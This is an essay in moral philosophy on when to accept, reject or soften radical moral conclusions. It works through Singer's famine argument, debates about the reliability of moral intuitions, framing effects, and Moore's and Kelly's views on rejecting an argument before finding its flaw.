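# Radical Moral Conclusions and Their Softened Versions: When to Accept, Reject or Moderate a Thesis That Seems Too Extreme

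## What makes a moral conclusion radical, and what can one do with it?

In moral philosophy, a radical conclusion is a moral claim that departs far from what most people now believe or do. Two examples are that well-off people must give away most of what they have, and that insects matter more in total than humans. Philosophers usually argue for such claims from premises that look uncontroversial, so each step seems acceptable but the conclusion does not. The reader can accept the conclusion, reject one of the steps, or replace the conclusion with a less extreme claim, called a softened version. Philosophers disagree about when each response is reasonable.

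### Singer's argument

The best-known example is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but donors had given only about £65 million in total. Britain had given less than £15 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million.

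Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy his clothes. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, and Singer proposes a general principle that would explain why. With the principle as its second premise, the argument runs:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it.
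3. People in rich countries can prevent a good deal of such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore, people in rich countries ought to prevent it.

This is more demanding than it sounds because it applies repeatedly. Once a donor has saved one child, another is still in danger, premise 3 is still true of the donor, and so the conclusion applies again. It stops applying only when a further gift would cause the donor and the donor's family as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer calls this the level of marginal utility, and admits that a donor who reached it would live much as a Bengali refugee does. He also holds that people ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this sort. In his view, neither the distance of the victims nor the number of other people who could help changes what each person ought to do.

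### Some vocabulary

MIT's *Guide to Logic and Argumentation* (2015) defines an argument as a list of sentences, of which the last is the conclusion and the rest are premises. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The conclusion of a sound argument is true, so anyone who thinks a conclusion is false must think that the argument is invalid or that some premise is false. Premise 2 is a principle, meaning a general premise that covers indefinitely many cases. Teaching notes from Pomona College treat the pond case as evidence for the principle, on the ground that it best explains why one must save the child, but a single case in which the principle gives the wrong answer would refute it.

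Most commentators, including many who reject Singer's argument, have assumed that it is valid. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, examines the versions Singer has published and disagrees. The most famous wording, from 2009, concludes that anyone who does not donate to aid agencies is doing something wrong. But someone who doesn't donate might help by volunteering, campaigning for better trade policy or starting a charity, in which case the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. The version above escapes this objection because its conclusion concerns preventing the suffering by any means. Luczak accepts a similar argument from Singer's book *Practical Ethics* as valid, once one adds the premise that extreme poverty exists.

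The correction is right, but it softens the conclusion less than one might hope. After each effort, premise 2 applies again to a campaigner who could do more with little sacrifice, just as it does to a donor. Singer sympathised with people who thought campaigning more important than giving.

A person has an intuition when a claim seems true or false to them before they consider any argument for it. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, compares intuitions to perceptions in that both can mislead, and a person can have either without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than another even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Similarly, a person might accept Singer's conclusion even though it still seems false to them.

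Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences make it easy to see how strongly the premises of a valid argument support its conclusion. Suppose a reader gives each of Singer's three premises a credence of 0.9. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 0.3, so the reader's credence in the conclusion ought to be at least 0.7. If the reader thinks the conclusion is only 10% likely, the four credences are inconsistent, and the reader has to change at least one of them.

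### Four responses

Logic does not determine whether to accept a radical conclusion or give up one of the premises that lead to it. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, illustrates this with modus ponens, the pattern "if P then Q; P; so Q". Someone who believes both premises need not come to believe Q, because Q may be absurd, and then it may be wiser to stop believing a premise. For Harman, reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which includes dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. A person who rejects P because Q is absurd reasons by modus tollens: "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". *One Man's Modus Ponens*, by Gwern, explains the philosophers' saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens.

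The first response to a valid argument with an unwelcome conclusion is to accept the conclusion. Philosophers call this biting the bullet when the conclusion seems implausible even to the person accepting it. Singer thinks the conclusion must stand, "however strange it appears", unless someone rejects his principle or finds a fault in the reasoning. He expects almost everyone, presumably including himself, to do less than they ought to, and he denies that this is evidence against the duty. But he thinks a philosopher who takes the conclusion seriously should at least start acting on it.

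One can instead deny a premise. Some critics deny premise 3 because they doubt that aid works. Libertarians deny premise 2 because they think we owe other people only not to harm them. Travis Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, also denies premise 2, but without giving up duties to help. He grants that calling Singer's conclusion absurd does not refute it, so he offers a counterexample. Hackers are draining $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes and will continue until she reaches the bank. On her way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Each rescue takes about five minutes, and so costs her about $200. This happens every day for the rest of her life. Premise 2 implies that Lisa may never keep money for anything beyond the necessities. Timmerman thinks she may surely go to the theatre once in her remaining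 eighty years, and if she may, premise 2 is false.

The case is well made, since giving to the poor is more like Lisa's life than like a single rescue at a pond. It will not persuade an impartial consequentialist, who holds that the right act is the one with the best results, counting everyone equally. It also proves rather little, because allowing Lisa one evening at the theatre is enough to refute the principle but leaves nearly all of the burden in place. Timmerman is inclined to think that she must still rescue a great many children.

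Suspending judgment can be reasonable. Someone who discovers an inconsistency in their beliefs may lack the time or ability to work out the best way to fix it, and Harman thinks such a person should sometimes live with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated. He recommends this to most ordinary people faced with paradoxical arguments. In Singer's case this creates a practical problem, because someone who puts off deciding what to believe about famine relief still has to do something with this month's salary.

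The remaining option is to soften the conclusion, as Singer himself did by setting a more moderate principle beside the strong one. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to the essay uses the moderate principle and reads it as leaving people broad room for the personal projects that matter most to them, though almost everyone should still do much more for others than they do. Pledging a tenth of one's income is another softened version. The essay inspired the founders of Giving What We Can, an organisation that counts 11,083 people who have made this pledge.

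However, "give a tenth" can mean two things. One is that people with money to spare ought to give at least a tenth. This follows from Singer's conclusion, so someone who affirms it and goes no further has not judged the rest of that conclusion. The other is that they ought to give a tenth and have no duty to give more. This contradicts Singer's conclusion, so anyone who holds it has to say which premise is false, just as Timmerman does. Softening is therefore a real option, but one must still choose among the other three.

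### Four senses of "radical"

People who call a conclusion radical may be objecting to different things. Sometimes they mean that it is far from current practice. Singer suspected that most people, if caught off guard, would admit to spending considerable sums on things that have no moral significance by their own standards. Accepting that they should use that money to save lives would require them to change their behavior much more than their beliefs.

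A conclusion can also be radical only in being far from current belief. Bedke retells a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One world holds ten billion people who all live very well. Another holds people whose lives are barely worth living, but so many of them that the total welfare is much greater. The claim that the second world is better strikes most people as plainly false. Yet taken by itself, it only ranks two imaginary worlds and doesn't require anyone to act or give anything up.

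A conclusion can also be radical because of how much is lost by following it, as in Lisa's predicament. The loss need not fall only on the person who follows the view. *Some thoughts on moderation in doing good*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, mentions the deontologist (someone for whom certain acts are wrong whatever their results) who would not lie to save the entire world, and who would lose no more by this than everyone else.

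Finally, a conclusion may be radical in its scale. The same essay mentions radical environmentalists who think it would be better if humans died out. According to Singer's essay, even the moderate principle would require people to give so much that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

A conclusion can be radical in one of these senses but not another, so it helps to know which one someone means. The Shrimp Welfare Project "sounds a bit nuts at first", as 80,000 Hours puts it, but if shrimp turn out not to matter, the likely worst result is some wasted money. How far a conclusion departs from accepted belief also depends on whose beliefs it is compared with. To show that his conclusion would not have shocked everyone, Singer quoted the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has "in superabundance" belongs by natural right to the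 poor. The quotation shows that something like Singer's view was once respectable, though not that people lived by it. A duty to give up one's superabundance is also much lighter than a duty to give until one is nearly as poor as a refugee.

### Radical claims and extremist people

Critics often dismiss people with radical views as extremists. Case (2020), in *Moral Extremism*, argues that extremism is a vice of persons and defines it by three conditions. The extremist has a moral conviction, meaning a confident and stable moral judgment that moves her to act. She has invested strong emotion in it. Because of this, she cannot or will not consider competing moral considerations or evidence that might lead her to qualify the conviction. Case describes the result as moral tunnel vision.

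Case's clearest example concerns reducing the harm done by drink, an aim many people would find reasonable. During Prohibition, the United States government required poisons in industrial alcohol to deter people from drinking it. In New York City in 1926, according to a journalist whom Case quotes, poisonous alcohol sickened 1,200 people and killed 400. Wayne Wheeler, the effective leader of the Anti-Saloon League, replied that the government had no duty to supply drinkable alcohol and that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was "a deliberate suicide". Case doubts that Wheeler wanted anyone to die. Wheeler seems to have been so convinced of his cause that he lost sight of the deaths.

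The reverse combination is possible too. Abolitionism was a radical position in the United States when John Quincy Adams, a former president, went before the Supreme Court in 1841 and won the freedom of Africans who had rebelled aboard the slave ship *Amistad*. Adams was overly cautious and could never bring himself to condemn every slave owner he knew. John Brown served the same cause. In 1856 he and his followers dragged five supporters of slavery from their homes at night and killed them. He later ignored Frederick Douglass's warning that troops would surround him at Harpers Ferry, which they did. Case thinks Brown was probably an extremist, but concedes that it is hard to know what went on in Brown's mind.

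That difficulty is general, since the third condition concerns what a person is unable or unwilling to consider, and outsiders have to guess at this from conduct, but it is still the right thing to look for. Singer does not look like an extremist by this test, because in a postscript he took up a critic's objection and conceded that his moderate principle was too weak. A man who flies into a rage when someone suggests he might give more, and will not hear the argument, looks more like one, however ordinary his opinion. In a shorter piece, *What is Moral Extremism and Why Should We Care About It?*, Case adds that knowing that someone is an extremist gives us reason to doubt their judgment on certain questions, but that their cause may still be good.

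### Two ways to go wrong

People can be too easily led by argument or too resistant to it, and guarding against either error tends to increase the risk of the other. Someone who accepts every conclusion whose proof they cannot fault can be misled by anyone clever enough to hide the flaw. 80,000 Hours cites the Leninists as people who acted aggressively on a narrow theory of the greater good, with disastrous results. But someone who answers every unwelcome conclusion by declaring that a premise must be false will keep whatever morality they grew up with, and common sense once included the beliefs that slavery was the natural order and homosexuality was evil.

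One also cannot judge a conclusion simply by how outlandish it sounds. Singer observed that a proposal that everyone give away half their income will naturally seem absurd where people consider a wealthy man most generous for giving 5 percent. He thought the same proposal might seem narrow-minded in a society where nobody could have more than enough while others had too little.

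## Is the feeling that a conclusion is absurd evidence against it?

When a conclusion strikes people as absurd, they have an intuition that it is false. Singer's remark about giving away half one's income suggests that such intuitions vary between societies, but an imperfect source of evidence can still have some value.

A feeling of absurdity is evidence against a conclusion if false conclusions are more likely than true ones to feel absurd. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.7 in Singer's conclusion based on the premises alone, and that 90% of false conclusions of this sort feel absurd. The feeling should lower the reader's credence to about 0.2 if 10% of true conclusions of this sort also feel absurd, but only to about 0.6 if 60% of them do. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the dispute about intuitions is largely about what they might be.

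### Everyone starts from how things seem

Anyone who defends a moral claim by giving reasons eventually relies on something that simply seems true. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, holds that intuitions are to ethics roughly what observation is to our knowledge of the physical world, and that we have nowhere else to begin.

Singer's own argument depends on readers sharing two intuitions: that one must save the child in the pond, and that a child's distance makes no moral difference. A reader who rejected every intuition as unreliable would have to give up Singer's argument along with the objection to it.

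The philosopher Peter Unger attacked ordinary reactions at greater length. Huemer reports that Unger used a complex series of imaginary cases to argue that people's judgments follow rules they would never defend. One such rule is that speeding an object up is harder to justify than slowing one down when someone will suffer a serious loss. Most readers will agree with Unger that such rules are silly, but they will be relying on an intuition.

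Huemer presents the resulting conflict as three claims that most people find plausible: refusing to save the child in the pond is seriously wrong, refusing to give to famine relief is not, and it does not matter morally how conspicuous someone's suffering is. If conspicuousness explains why people react differently to the pond and the famine, these claims cannot all be true. Singer and Unger reject the claim about famine relief. On their view, though, a person who keeps most of her money does something morally comparable to murder. A sceptic can fairly ask whether this is easier to believe than the claim that conspicuousness matters a little.

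So the feeling that a conclusion is absurd is some evidence against it, but it may be weaker evidence than the intuitions that support the argument.

### Greene's experiments and Berker's reply

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, tries to show that moral intuitions are unreliable. Part of his evidence is a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt presented to people. A brother and sister on holiday have sex once. She is on the pill and he uses a condom, they both enjoy it, and keeping the secret brings them closer. Most people quickly answer that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the two might be harmed, although the story makes clear that they weren't. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Their reasons evidently did not produce this judgment, since they still hold it after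 giving those reasons up.

Joshua Greene, then at Princeton, used the trolley problem to look for the source of such verdicts in the brain. Most people think you should divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one. Most also think you should not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers are the same. Greene suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses a strong emotional response and that the thought of throwing a switch does not. He and his colleagues gave people dilemmas of both kinds in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They predicted that "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge would produce more activity in regions associated with emotion, and that the minority who approved of pushing would take longer to answer because they had to overcome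 an emotional reaction. Singer reports that the results, which he calls preliminary, matched both predictions.

Singer uses evolution to explain why many people would throw a switch to divert a trolley, killing one person to save five, but would not push a stranger in front of it to save the same number. For most of our history people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and natural selection gave us quick emotional responses to that sort of violence. Railway switches are too recent to have produced such a response. Singer thinks it is morally unimportant whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, so if we should throw the switch, we should push the stranger too. He doubts that evolution produced the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, because it gave us little concern for strangers as such, and he suggests calling that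 judgment a rational intuition.

If he is right, many objections to radical conclusions fail. Critics usually attack utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare, by describing a case in which it recommends something horrible.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Berker doubts both the data and the conclusions Singer and Greene draw from them. Greene's first paper reported two experiments with nine subjects each, and a later paper added thirty-two subjects. In the first paper, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of the act in a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to disapprove. But some of the personal dilemmas were hardly dilemmas, such as whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly said no to these, which lowered the average time for disapproval. Greene's team later conceded that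 they found no reliable difference without such cases, and four other researchers who reanalysed the data found that the data contradicted Greene's prediction. One brain region associated with emotion was also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer. Berker still thinks something like Greene's hypothesis may well be true.

His main objection would apply even if the data were perfect. If emotion does drive the verdict against pushing, that discredits the verdict only if emotions are a poor guide to morality, which many philosophers deny. Psychologists can call a habit of thought about probability a crude shortcut because they know the right answers independently, but in ethics the right answers are in dispute. An evolutionary origin wouldn't discredit the verdict either, since our ability to see that five deaths are worse than one presumably evolved too, as did our ability to do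 mathematics.

That leaves the claim that the verdict responds to whether the killing is up close, which is morally irrelevant. Berker agrees that closeness is irrelevant but doubts that it explains why we judge the cases differently. He cites an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm in which five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. You can push the turntable so that they swing clear, but it will then ram a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks you may push it, although this is about as hands-on as pushing someone off the footbridge. In any case, we judge whether a factor matters morally by thinking about it, and brain scans don't help with that.

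Berker seems right about the brain scans, but part of Singer's argument doesn't depend on them. We should trust a reaction less if it turns out to depend on something we ourselves consider irrelevant. That dependence has to be shown separately for each reaction. Greene compared close and distant ways of doing harm, so even flawless results would do little to explain why people balk at giving away most of their income, or at Parfit's enormous population of barely happy people.

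### Sorting intuitions

Huemer offers a more general method. He accepts that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort many moral intuitions, but points out that each does so in a predictable direction. Self-interest can be expected to make people approve of conduct that benefits them, and culture to make them approve of the customs they grew up with. There is less reason to suspect an intuition that leans in none of the expected directions.

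Finding that an intuition probably comes from one of these sources is a reason to stop relying on it (an undercutting defeater), but not a reason to believe the opposite (a rebutting defeater). If people would find a conclusion absurd whether or not it was true, their reaction should hardly change anyone's confidence in it.

Huemer therefore recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together and not relying heavily on any single one. He also recommends setting aside intuitions that few people share or that are specific to one's own culture, and distrusting those that favour oneself or behaviour likely to spread one's genes.

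Huemer illustrates the value of agreement with six witnesses to a robbery, whom a detective questions separately. Two give the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be fairly sure of the number that two of them gave, since the odds of such a match by chance are about one in 145 million. Huemer thinks that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might pick them out in the same way, by their agreement with each other. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because people who share a moral outlook often learned it from the same parents and teachers, while his witnesses had no chance to confer.

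Huemer also sorts intuitions by how general they are. Judgments about particular cases are the most easily influenced by emotion and custom. The statement that killing deformed infants is acceptable stirs people much more than the statement that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it, although philosophers have used the abstract principle to defend the killing. Abstract principles have a different weakness: people accept them after thinking only of typical cases. For instance, the principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet to arrive kills him, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Moderately general rules, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses.

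Huemer most trusts formal intuitions, which do not call anything in particular good or bad. One is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Another is that if each of two acts is wrong, it is wrong to do both. He applies the second to the common view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they benefit someone else slightly more. For example, one act might lower Ann's welfare by one unit and raise Ben's by two, while another lowers Ben's by one and raises Ann's by two. On the common view, each act may be wrong, yet doing both leaves Ann and Ben each one unit better off and harms nobody. Huemer lists several replies and does not claim that this refutes the common view, but he thinks such conflicts could justify giving it up.

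The method favours radical conclusions in some areas because it discounts the intuitions people usually bring against them. Sexual morality is Huemer's clearest case. People have strong feelings about it, their attitudes differ greatly between societies, and evolution easily explains many of the attitudes they share. He would reject almost all of conventional sexual morality, keeping only what follows from general principles of benevolence and respect, and would give almost no weight to the feeling against the brother and sister in Haidt's example. He also approves of the way Singer defends some infanticide. Singer set aside the common horror of it on the grounds that we evolved to protect babies, that they look small and helpless, and that Plato, Aristotle and Seneca accepted the killing of deformed newborns.

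This last example shows how far one could go wrong with the method. Evolution would have made parents protective of babies whether or not babies had a right to life, which is a reason for caution. But it would also have made parents think their children's pain was bad, and they are surely correct about that. Huemer says that one should distrust such intuitions particularly when they don't fit with others. Without this qualification, one might also distrust the intuition that children's pain is bad.

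The rules also have different implications for different radical conclusions. The intuition that people may keep their money is open to obvious suspicion because it favours those who have it, although limits on sacrifice may have better support than this intuition. Few people gain by preferring Parfit's smaller, happier world, so Huemer's method gives much less reason to dismiss that preference, even though it gives extra weight to the formal principles used in the best-known arguments for the larger world.

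### What order and wording do to moral judgments

Huemer mostly infers bias from what an intuition favours. Psychologists can test for distortion more directly by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether people's verdicts change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found that order affected all three groups' verdicts to a similar extent. Order even affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw them last.

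Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to remove the effect. Their subjects were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated a version of the switch case and either the pushing case or a variant in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The experimenters asked a random half to think about how they would respond to other versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

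| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a person | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping a person by lever | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who had just condemned pushing tended to rate the switch similarly, so 45% rated the two cases equally when the switch came second, but only 24% when it came first. The order affected philosophers at least as much as the others. Among professors specialising in ethics, most of whom saw one of the two companion cases, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26% when the switch came first to 56% when it came second. That is a larger change than among the other philosophers, though the difference may be due to chance.

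Wording had a larger effect. Subjects chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. In the first such case they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the experimenters described the outcomes as deaths, but only 32% did when the experimenters described them as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Making subjects reflect did not reduce these effects, nor did familiarity with the problems or a previously settled opinion about them. An earlier finding, that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed double effect, did not replicate.

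In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimates how often a change in presentation reverses a moral verdict. If 90% of people call an act right under one presentation and 20% under another, she reasons, about 70 in every 100 would have answered differently had they seen the other version. Across the published studies of moral judgment, she found that on average about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason against it. She is replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had suggested that a belief is unjustified when the chance of error is as high as 45%.

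Her estimate is probably too generous. If a change of order moves ten people from yes to no and another ten from no to yes, the percentages stay the same, so comparing one group with another misses the effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people under different presentations, using four types of framing, and concluded that the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strong an intuition is even when the verdict stays the same. This matters when weighing a conclusion's absurdity against the plausibility of its premises, because the comparison depends partly on how absurd the conclusion seems.

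Other recent evidence is mixed. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled published experiments on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments. They found an effect that shrank considerably, but did not vanish, when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. In the study described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested five well-known biases, expert ethicists were prone to some of them, though in some cases slightly less so than lay people.

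Judgments about extreme cases seem to be more stable. In the 2015 experiment, the average rating for pushing moved by 0.3 of a point, while the rating for the switch moved by a whole point. In another trolley study that Demaree-Cotton reviews, the share of people who found the switch acceptable fell from 94% to 78% when the footbridge case came first, while the share who accepted pushing went from 46% to 48%. Research outside ethics also finds that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes or when the thing they are judging is very good or very bad. So a feeling that a conclusion is outrageous is probably more stable than an opinion about a close call. Extending this to Singer's conclusion or to insects is a guess, because most of these experiments used cases such as trolleys and drownings.

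A steady judgment can also be false. A convinced slaveholder would have defended slavery whatever order the questions came in. And if judgments about intermediate cases change most easily, that is a problem for softened versions, whose appeal is often just that they feel about right.

### The pull of the middle

A softened version may also attract people because it sits in the middle of the options. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky showed this tendency, which they call extremeness aversion, for consumer goods in *Choice in Context* (1992). People choosing between a cheap Minolta camera and a better, more expensive one split about evenly. The researchers offered another group the same two cameras and a third that was better still and cost much more. In that group, 57% chose the middle camera, and the rest divided about equally between the other two. The third camera gave nobody a new reason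 to prefer the middle one to the cheap one.

Giving a tenth of one's income is the extreme option for someone who has only considered giving 1% or 5%. Once Singer's conclusion is added to the options, a tenth becomes the sensible compromise, although nothing about the poor or the donor has changed. It is unclear whether this effect is as strong for moral theses as for cameras, but anyone drawn to a compromise could ask whether it would still appeal to them if the extreme view had never come up.

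If many well-informed people estimate a quantity independently, and are as likely to guess too high as too low, a figure near the middle is probably close to the truth. An arbitrary list of options does not meet those conditions, and neither does a political spectrum. Jason Sorens, in Cato Unbound's *Against Moderate Politics*, argues that political moderation averages the alternatives on offer in one society at one time, and so depends on what those happen to be. For decades, moderate Northerners in the United States criticised abolitionists for wanting to put slavery on the agenda of Congress. In the Jim Crow South, Martin Luther King Jr. faced white moderates who deplored both segregation and civil disobedience against it.

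Sorens goes further and suggests that in politics the truth is often least likely to lie in the middle. He thinks that if all sane adults have exactly the same rights, libertarianism plausibly follows, and that if states have rights no individual has, the ordinary view of government is more likely to be true. He finds it hard to say what a view halfway between these would be. His suggestion may hold for questions with only two coherent answers, but "How much must I give?" has coherent answers ranging from nothing to nearly everything. Sorens also mostly chooses examples in which moderates did badly, and it would be easy to list zealots who did worse. A thesis's position between two others is, by itself, almost no evidence for or against it.

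### The historical record

People who defend radical conclusions often point out that many claims now taken for granted once seemed absurd. The standard example is the claim that slavery should be abolished. Similarly, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in an essay written in about 1785 that sex between men did no harm that could justify punishing it. England hanged men for it until 1835. Bentham did not dare to publish the essay, which first appeared in full in 1978.

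Singer notes that in 1907 Hastings Rashdall thought he could refute hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that pleasure is the only good, by arguing that it could not explain the value of sexual purity. Few philosophers would now try this. Later in the century H. J. McCloskey objected that utilitarianism might require a sheriff to frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others, and that objection still troubles people, including some utilitarians. Both men used the same form of argument against much the same theory, and presumably both felt sure of their intuitions.

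Radical claims have also won acceptance and turned out to be terrible. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted governments to prevent people they considered unfit from having children. Many were educated reformers who believed that science supported them and that they were acting for the good of future generations. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one, and over the following decades American states sterilised tens of thousands of people. Someone who could not fault the eugenicists' biology but felt that the proposal was monstrous would have been right to trust that feeling.

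Adding more examples to either list would not show how often a claim that seems absurd is true. For that we would need to know how many such claims there have been, and most of those that went nowhere have been forgotten. The sorting also depends on present opinion. We count abolition as a success and eugenics as a disaster because we now think slavery and forced sterilisation wrong, so the record cannot be a wholly independent check on our present intuitions. For example, Singer cites ancient approval of infanticide as a sign that our horror is parochial, while most people would put it on the list of things the ancients got wrong.

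The examples show that a conclusion can seem absurd to nearly everyone and still be true. They also partly fit Huemer's advice to distrust intuitions that favour oneself. Slaveholders profited from their intuitions, but the people who wanted Bentham's contemporaries hanged gained nothing by it.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues more broadly that our own society is probably committing some serious wrong that it does not recognise. One of his arguments is inductive. Most past societies did so, usually with a clear conscience, and we have little reason to think ours is an exception. His other argument is that a society must get every important moral question right to avoid catastrophe, and there are many it could get wrong, such as who counts morally, what is good for them, and what we owe to distant or future people.

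Suppose there are twenty such questions and we are 95% sure of our answer to each. If the errors are independent, the chance that we have made at least one is about 64%. They probably aren't fully independent, since a society that is careless about one question may be careless about others, and this would lower the figure. Still, a reader could accept Williams's conclusion and think each particular radical claim very unlikely. In the example, each has a probability of only 5%, and the argument gives us no way to tell which of them is true. Williams therefore recommends putting more effort into finding out what we are doing wrong, and building institutions flexible enough to change quickly once we find out.

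## Can an argument be rejected before its flaw is found?

Anyone who looks for wrongs that their society overlooks, as Williams recommends, will hear arguments for conclusions they cannot believe. Often they won't be able to say which premise is false. Timmerman offers a counterexample to Singer's principle, but many readers reject Singer's conclusion without having one. Some philosophers think this can be reasonable.

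### Moore's pencil

The best-known defence of rejecting an argument before finding its flaw comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958). He was answering sceptics, who argue that nobody knows whether anything exists outside their own mind. In one lecture he held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and claimed to have proved that an external world exists. Elsewhere he replied to Bertrand Russell, whose view implied that Moore did not know he was holding a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions behind Russell's view and said he was more certain that he did know this than that any one of them was true, "let alone all four".

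McPherson (2009) points out in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* that Moore did not explain what was wrong with Russell's argument. Moore only compared how certain he was of two things. Philosophers now call a belief a Moorean fact if it would be the more certain one in every such comparison.

The same move can be made in ethics. According to moral error theory, nothing is right or wrong. McPherson considers the reply that torturing innocent children for fun is wrong, so the theory must be false. A critic of Singer could likewise say that it is obviously permissible to keep most of an ordinary salary, so one of Singer's premises must be false, even if the critic can't say which. Timmerman's argument has the same form, but he used a different case, where he hoped the verdict would be clearer, instead of relying on the verdict in dispute as this critic does.

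### How doubts add up

Someone who refuses to accept the conclusion of a valid argument is committed to doubting its premises. A person's uncertainty about a claim can be defined as 1 minus their credence in it. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This rule is associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams.

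If a valid argument has three premises, each with a probability of 0.9, its conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7, because the premises' uncertainties add up to 0.3. With ten premises at 0.95, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.5, although each premise is more probable than any of the three. These minimums assume the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. If the ten premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.6, and the conclusion must be at least that likely.

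Suppose someone gives the conclusion a credence of 0.05. The premises must then have a total uncertainty of at least 0.95. If there are three premises and she keeps two of them at 0.9, she has to lower the third to 0.25, so she must think it is probably false. If there are ten, she can lower each from 0.95 to 0.905. She will still think each premise is very likely true and have no idea which is false, but she will be almost sure that at least one is.

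So Moore's position is at least consistent, and it is much easier to hold against a long argument than a short one. Singer's argument has only three premises, so a reader who rejects its conclusion this firmly must either seriously doubt one of them or give each a credence of about 0.68. A reader who suspects that the argument is invalid can count that doubt too, but a few percentage points make little difference.

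Raising the conclusion to 0.7 would also restore consistency. So would adjusting both sides, for instance by lowering the three premises to 0.8 and raising the conclusion to 0.4. The rule excludes only the original combination, and logic alone is not enough to determine which repair is right.

### Kelly on what should give way

Thomas Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision*, looks for a way to decide whether to reject an argument before finding its flaw. He treats the failure to find a flaw as something to explain. There may be no flaw, or the reader may not be clever or well informed enough to see it. If the second explanation is better, the reader should not change their mind. Kelly remarks that this would be an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, since it rests on the reader's low opinion of their own abilities.

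He sympathizes with Moore but thinks the usual accounts of why Moore was right fail. On one account, people should keep whichever belief is more plausible. But plausibility is how true something seems, and a claim can still seem true after someone has disproved it. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege assumed that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This still sounds right, although it leads to a contradiction.

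Another view is that people should keep whichever belief they were more confident of before they heard the argument. Kelly objects that such confidence often depends on assuming that no good argument exists on the other side. He is sure that the next American president will be a Democrat or a Republican, partly because he expects any case against this to be feeble. If someone then produces a strong case, he has learned something that his earlier confidence did not take into account. As a child he was sure that the Earth stood still, probably surer than he was of some of the claims that changed his mind, but he was not irrational to change it.

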